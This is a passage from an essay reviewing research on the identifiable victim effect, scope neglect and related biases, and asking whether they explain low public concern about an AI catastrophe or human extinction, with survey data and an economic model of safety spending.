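The evidence from choices with real consequences is mixed. Lesner and Rasmussen's donors, who were spending their own money, showed no clear preference. In *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* (2015), Wiss, Andersson and colleagues let 1,232 people in Sweden and the United States decide who would benefit from a real donation of measles vaccine. One child in Kenya would get it by default, but participants could redirect it to five other children. Among the Americans, 46% left the vaccine with the single child when they knew his name and face, compared with 31% when they did not. In the first Swedish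 experiment, identifying the child made people less likely to choose him (26% against 37%), and in the second it made almost no difference. Wiss and colleagues linked the negative effect to a feeling that one child should not get special treatment.

The American result is probably the best recent evidence for the effect, because the sample was fairly large and the decisions were real, although the researchers paid for the vaccine and participants gave up nothing. An almost identical task gave the opposite result among Swedish students, which suggests that the setting can change the outcome.

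Some proponents have looked for the conditions under which the effect appears. *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* (Sabato and Kogut, 2021) reports experiments in which people in a negative mood gave more to identified victims, but people in a positive mood did not. Mood could explain the null results in large studies only if most of the participants were in a positive mood. An effect that depends on mood is also less useful to charities, which rarely know what mood their donors are in.

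The failed replications have not changed how the effect is usually presented. Deborah Small, first author of the Rokia paper, still held in a 2023 interview with Social Science Space that a face tends to raise more money than a statistic about tens of thousands of people. Psychologists also continue to apply the idea outside charity. *A Life, Not a Nameless Victim* (2026) tests whether photographs of murder victims taken before their deaths influence jurors' judgments of guilt.

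### One victim, many victims and the share saved

The singularity effect and compassion fade concern the number of victims, so they could be real even if identifying a victim made no difference. A separate meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues (2019) covers them, with 95 samples and 13,259 people. Moche and colleagues cite it for the finding that helping feels less rewarding, and seems to achieve less, as the group grows. Their own 2022 deliberation experiments also fit the singularity effect. But Majumder's team found no preference for a single child in a larger sample, and Hart's team found none between one woman and five or between one girl and many.

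People who give the same total to eight children as to one leave large groups badly underfunded, even if they have no special feeling for a single victim. A method called unit asking can make donors more sensitive to numbers. They first say how much they would give to one child, then how much to the whole group. In Moche and colleagues' first experiment, this raised the average pledge to 20 children from $47.09 to $89.92. In another experiment, people who answered only the group question did not give significantly more to 200 children than to 20, while those who had first considered a smaller number gave $203.67 to the 200 and $62.92 to the 20.

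The proportion effect was Jenni and Loewenstein's best candidate for the cause of the identifiable victim effect. Small and Loewenstein noted that two other papers in the same 1997 journal issue had similar results. In 2021 researchers replicated two studies from one of those papers, by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, with 4,799 people in five rounds of data collection. In one study, people say how many lives a medical research program would have to save to deserve funding, and they require more when the disease threatens more people. Both replications of this study succeeded, with a partial eta squared of .62 in one and .24 in the other, compared with .55 in the original.

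The other study asks people to judge aid that would save the same number of lives in refugee camps of different sizes. All three replications failed, and participants leaned toward saving the smaller share of the larger camp. The proportion effect therefore has stronger support than the effect Jenni and Loewenstein wanted to explain with it, but it depends heavily on the question asked. The version that replicates also may not reflect a bias, because a program against a more widespread disease has more lives to save and people may reasonably expect more from it.

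None of these studies bears directly on the cleanest result of the early experiments, Small and Loewenstein's 2003 finding that people give more once a recipient has been chosen. The 2016 meta-analysis did not count the recipients as victims and so excluded their paper. The large replications varied names, faces, stories and numbers, but not whether the recipient had already been chosen.

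## Why the victims of an AI catastrophe may get less concern

An AI catastrophe is a disaster in which people misuse AI or lose control of it, and millions of people, or everyone, die. It may never happen, and no draw or decision has determined who its victims would be. If it does happen, many of its victims are alive today and don't know they will be victims, so no charity can print their photographs or tell their stories. There would also be too many of them to picture. If people help identified victims more than statistical ones, they may do too little to prevent an AI catastrophe, even though they would make great sacrifices for any one victim they knew about.

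*Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (Quist, 2019) makes much the same argument about existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the end of civilization. It covers eight of them, including AI, asteroids and nuclear war, taken from Bryan Walsh's book *End Times*. The article uses "identifiable victim effect" to mean greater empathy with one person than with a group, which is really the singularity effect, and also discusses Slovic's psychic numbing. A forum post, *Anchoring focalism and the identifiable victim effect*, lists the effect among the biases in judging extinction risks, on the grounds that people attend to concrete cases rather than abstract possibilities.

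Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, discussed scope neglect in a chapter on cognitive biases and global risks. Scope neglect is the tendency for people's concern to barely increase with the size of a problem. In one study he describes, people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death from drinking water only quadrupled what people would pay to avoid it. Yudkowsky also suspected that extinction puts people in a different frame of mind. He wrote that people who would never dream of hurting a child hear about it and say that maybe humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He called this an anecdotal observation, because there were no experiments yet on the psychology of existential risks.

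### Testing the claim feature by feature

The claim bundles together several differences between identified and statistical victims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Feature of statistical victims | Does it apply to an AI catastrophe? | Does it reduce concern in experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has selected them | Yes, unless everyone dies | Yes, in two experiments from 2003, which the large replications did not cover |
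| Their deaths are uncertain | Yes | Perhaps: it lowered separate ratings, with no detectable effect in direct comparisons |
| They have no face or story | Yes | Jenni and Loewenstein found no effect, and most large replications found none either |
| There are very many of them | Yes | Mixed results for one victim against several, but concern often grows far more slowly than the number |
| Help must come before the event | Yes | No: in one study, more people rated prevention above rescue than the reverse |
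| They are a small share of the reference group | No, in the case of extinction | Sometimes, depending on the question |

Selection has the cleanest evidence, but it applies only loosely to AI. Small and Loewenstein's donors knew that one of four families would get a house, but not which one. We know exactly who would die in an extinction, and are uncertain only about whether it will happen.

Uncertainty may also reduce concern. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. If people would rather gamble with lives than accept certain deaths, they should find that chance less alarming than 80 million certain deaths. But people also insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, so they may not give too little weight to a small chance of a huge loss.

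An AI catastrophe is vivid in some ways. Yudkowsky complained that news stories about AI cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such films give people familiar images of AI out of control but leave them feeling that the danger belongs with superhero villains. The real victims remain faceless. Most of them need not be far away in time, though. Walsh points out that people alive today would be the first victims of every existential risk except climate change.

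### When the victims are everyone

The reference group is the biggest problem for the claim. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people in it, including everyone who reads about the risk and their families. The proportion effect, Jenni and Loewenstein's favored explanation, therefore predicts more concern about extinction than about other disasters. By that measure, the victims of extinction are more like Jessica McClure than like the patients in Schelling's hospitals.

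A disaster that killed 10 million people would kill 0.125% of humanity, whereas extinction would kill everyone. Nobody would know beforehand who the 10 million would be. The claim that victims may get less concern is therefore more convincing for a catastrophe that most people survive than for extinction. But much depends on where the victims live. If all 10 million lived in one city, the reference group could be that city rather than humanity, and the victims could again be 100% of it.

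The claim that victims of an AI catastrophe get less concern could still hold for extinction if people consider only their own odds. A 1% chance of extinction gives each person a 1% chance of dying, which is close to the statistical end of Jenni and Loewenstein's continuum. Each person would face the same odds from a disease that was certain to kill 80 million people at random. But people who picture the extinction itself imagine everyone dying. The theory doesn't specify which view people will take, so it gives no firm prediction until someone has chosen how to describe the risk.

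The way a policy is described can greatly affect how much people support it. In an experiment on airport safety that Yudkowsky recounts, people rated their support for new equipment from 0 to 20. Equipment that would save 150 lives got an average rating of 10.4, while equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives got 13.6. A policy that lowered the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9% could be described as saving 8 million lives in expectation, removing a tenth of the danger, or improving each person's chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point. These descriptions would probably raise different amounts of money.

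Telling readers that they would be among the victims may not make them more concerned. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They base this on general research about mortality and did not test it on AI.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 183 Americans in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* and found that 78% considered human extinction bad. On average, the respondents also thought that reducing the risk of extinction deserved funding somewhat more than other areas of government, such as education and health care.

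The researchers then used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. The first step kills more people, but only the second ends humanity's future. The table gives the share who thought the second step was worse.

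| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity reaches a utopia unless it dies out | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people feel strongly for those who would be killed and overlook the loss of the future. The infertility version only partly supports this, because it did not differ significantly from the plain version in the American sample. If the conclusion is right, it is a problem for the claim that the victims of an AI catastrophe get less concern. The billions who would die have no names or faces in these questions, yet participants cared about them strongly. The people who get too little concern would be the later generations who are never born.

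The result is consistent with people caring about the difference between nearly everyone and everyone dying. Killing 80% of people means 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest means another 1.6 billion, so anyone who judged the second loss worse had to treat it as more than four times as bad per death. Judging how bad something would be also costs nothing, unlike donating.

### Counting the victims anyway

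It is possible to value preventing a death without knowing who the victim would be. At $10 million per statistical life, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each person (0.001 × $10 million). *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) builds on this method. Avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000).

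Jones, an economist at Stanford, models a typical person who divides their income between consumption and safety for about ten years, after which extinction either happens or doesn't. This person should go on spending until another dollar buys no more survival than it is worth. At that point:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious figures of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 0.018, so about 1.8% of income should go to safety.

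That is a rough estimate, because η and δ both change as spending rises. In the full model, Jones assumes that the risk starts at 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3%. These results put no weight on future generations, and counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5%.

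Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it. For example, with a starting risk of 0.1% and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, no spending would be worthwhile.

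The weakest part is the effectiveness of spending, which Jones assumes without measurements. The $10 million figure also comes from choices about risks much smaller than 1%. The model partly allows for this, since each further dollar taken from consumption hurts more than the last.

Jones's calculation counts only people's interest in their own survival, so even a population with no sympathy for strangers would often have reason to spend a lot on reducing AI risk. If people spend too little by this standard, they are neglecting themselves as well, and the identifiable victim effect cannot be the whole explanation. As a benchmark, Jones uses Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a virus with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, although he sees little sign that this was the right amount. Most of the people this protected were also statistical victims, but almost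 nobody could doubt that the threat existed.

### Named teenagers and unnamed millions

AI already has identified victims. The best known are Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, including a widely publicized statement by leading researchers in 2023. These searches rose in late August 2025, when the press covered Raine's death and the lawsuit that followed. Searches for "AI extinction" remained very low throughout.

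The identifiable victim effect would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Raine's death had already happened, so nobody had to be persuaded that the danger was real. He was young, many parents could imagine the same thing happening in their own homes, and there was a company to blame. A lawsuit over a death also requires that someone has died, so identified victims have a route into court and the news that future victims lack. Lawmakers do not always wait for an identified victim, however. In 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots and another that addresses catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models.

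Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Of the six themes, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last. The researchers, some of whom work for an organization that campaigns on AI, recommend building public support around jobs and children.

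The test compared themes, however, and did not vary whether a victim was identified. Workers who may lose their jobs to AI are statistical victims, yet messages about them did better than those on any other theme. The message closest to a personal story was one of the least successful: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People seem to have responded to harms they could imagine in their own lives, whether or not a specific person had suffered them.

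### Other explanations for neglect

Many people may doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In the last, participants rated existential harms as less likely within ten years than immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They rated the impact of both as about equal, even though an existential harm could kill everybody. This looks like scope neglect, although a scale from 1 to 10 leaves little room to rate anything much higher than a serious harm. Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing such harm, but did not consistently reduce their worries about immediate harms.

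The identifiable victim effect is not evidence that people who think the risk is tiny are wrong, though they may be. Yudkowsky warned his readers about using psychology this way: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?"

Doubt about the danger cannot fully explain the lower concern, because some people believe in the danger and still give it a low priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since an issue can matter to someone without being one of their top two.

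Distance in time may also reduce concern. Schubert and colleagues cite two older studies in which most of those who expected extinction placed it at least 500 years away. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found more concern about the near future, with the median American putting the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%. Even so, the median American thought the chance would have to reach 30% before prevention became society's highest priority.

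The same research suggests that concern depends heavily on which other issues people are weighing. Asked about extinction by itself, the median American wanted 11% of global income to go toward preventing it, which is in the range of Jones's figures for AI alone. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, all of which have victims today. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may put present suffering first, but they did not examine this closely.

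The researchers tested whether better reasoning would change people's priorities. In one experiment, some participants first said how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold they then set for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they ranked extinction no higher against other issues than the control group did. Training in how to multiply probabilities by consequences did not raise its priority either. People's priorities seem to depend on something other than these calculations, which could be sympathy for identified victims but could equally be a moral view about what governments are for.

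A sense of powerlessness probably matters too. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 92.4% of Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction. But when respondents rated who could make a meaningful difference on a seven-point scale, they gave governments 5.78 and ordinary citizens 3.04. The donors who read about Rokia were given an envelope and promised that their money would change her life, while somebody who worries about AI has nothing so simple to do.

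Yudkowsky adds that people look to one another before they act. In one experiment, 75% of people who were alone in a room reported smoke coming under the door, but only 10% did when two others in the room deliberately ignored the smoke.

No published experiment appears to have varied whether the victims of an AI catastrophe are identified, so nobody has measured how much the effect adds to these other causes. A test could borrow Small and Loewenstein's design. All participants would read that a faulty AI system will cut the power to a hospital in one of four towns, and half would also read that the fault has already determined which town, without learning its name. All participants could then give real money toward a backup generator. The groups would have to be far larger than those in the 2003 study to detect a difference as small as the average in the 2016 meta-analysis.
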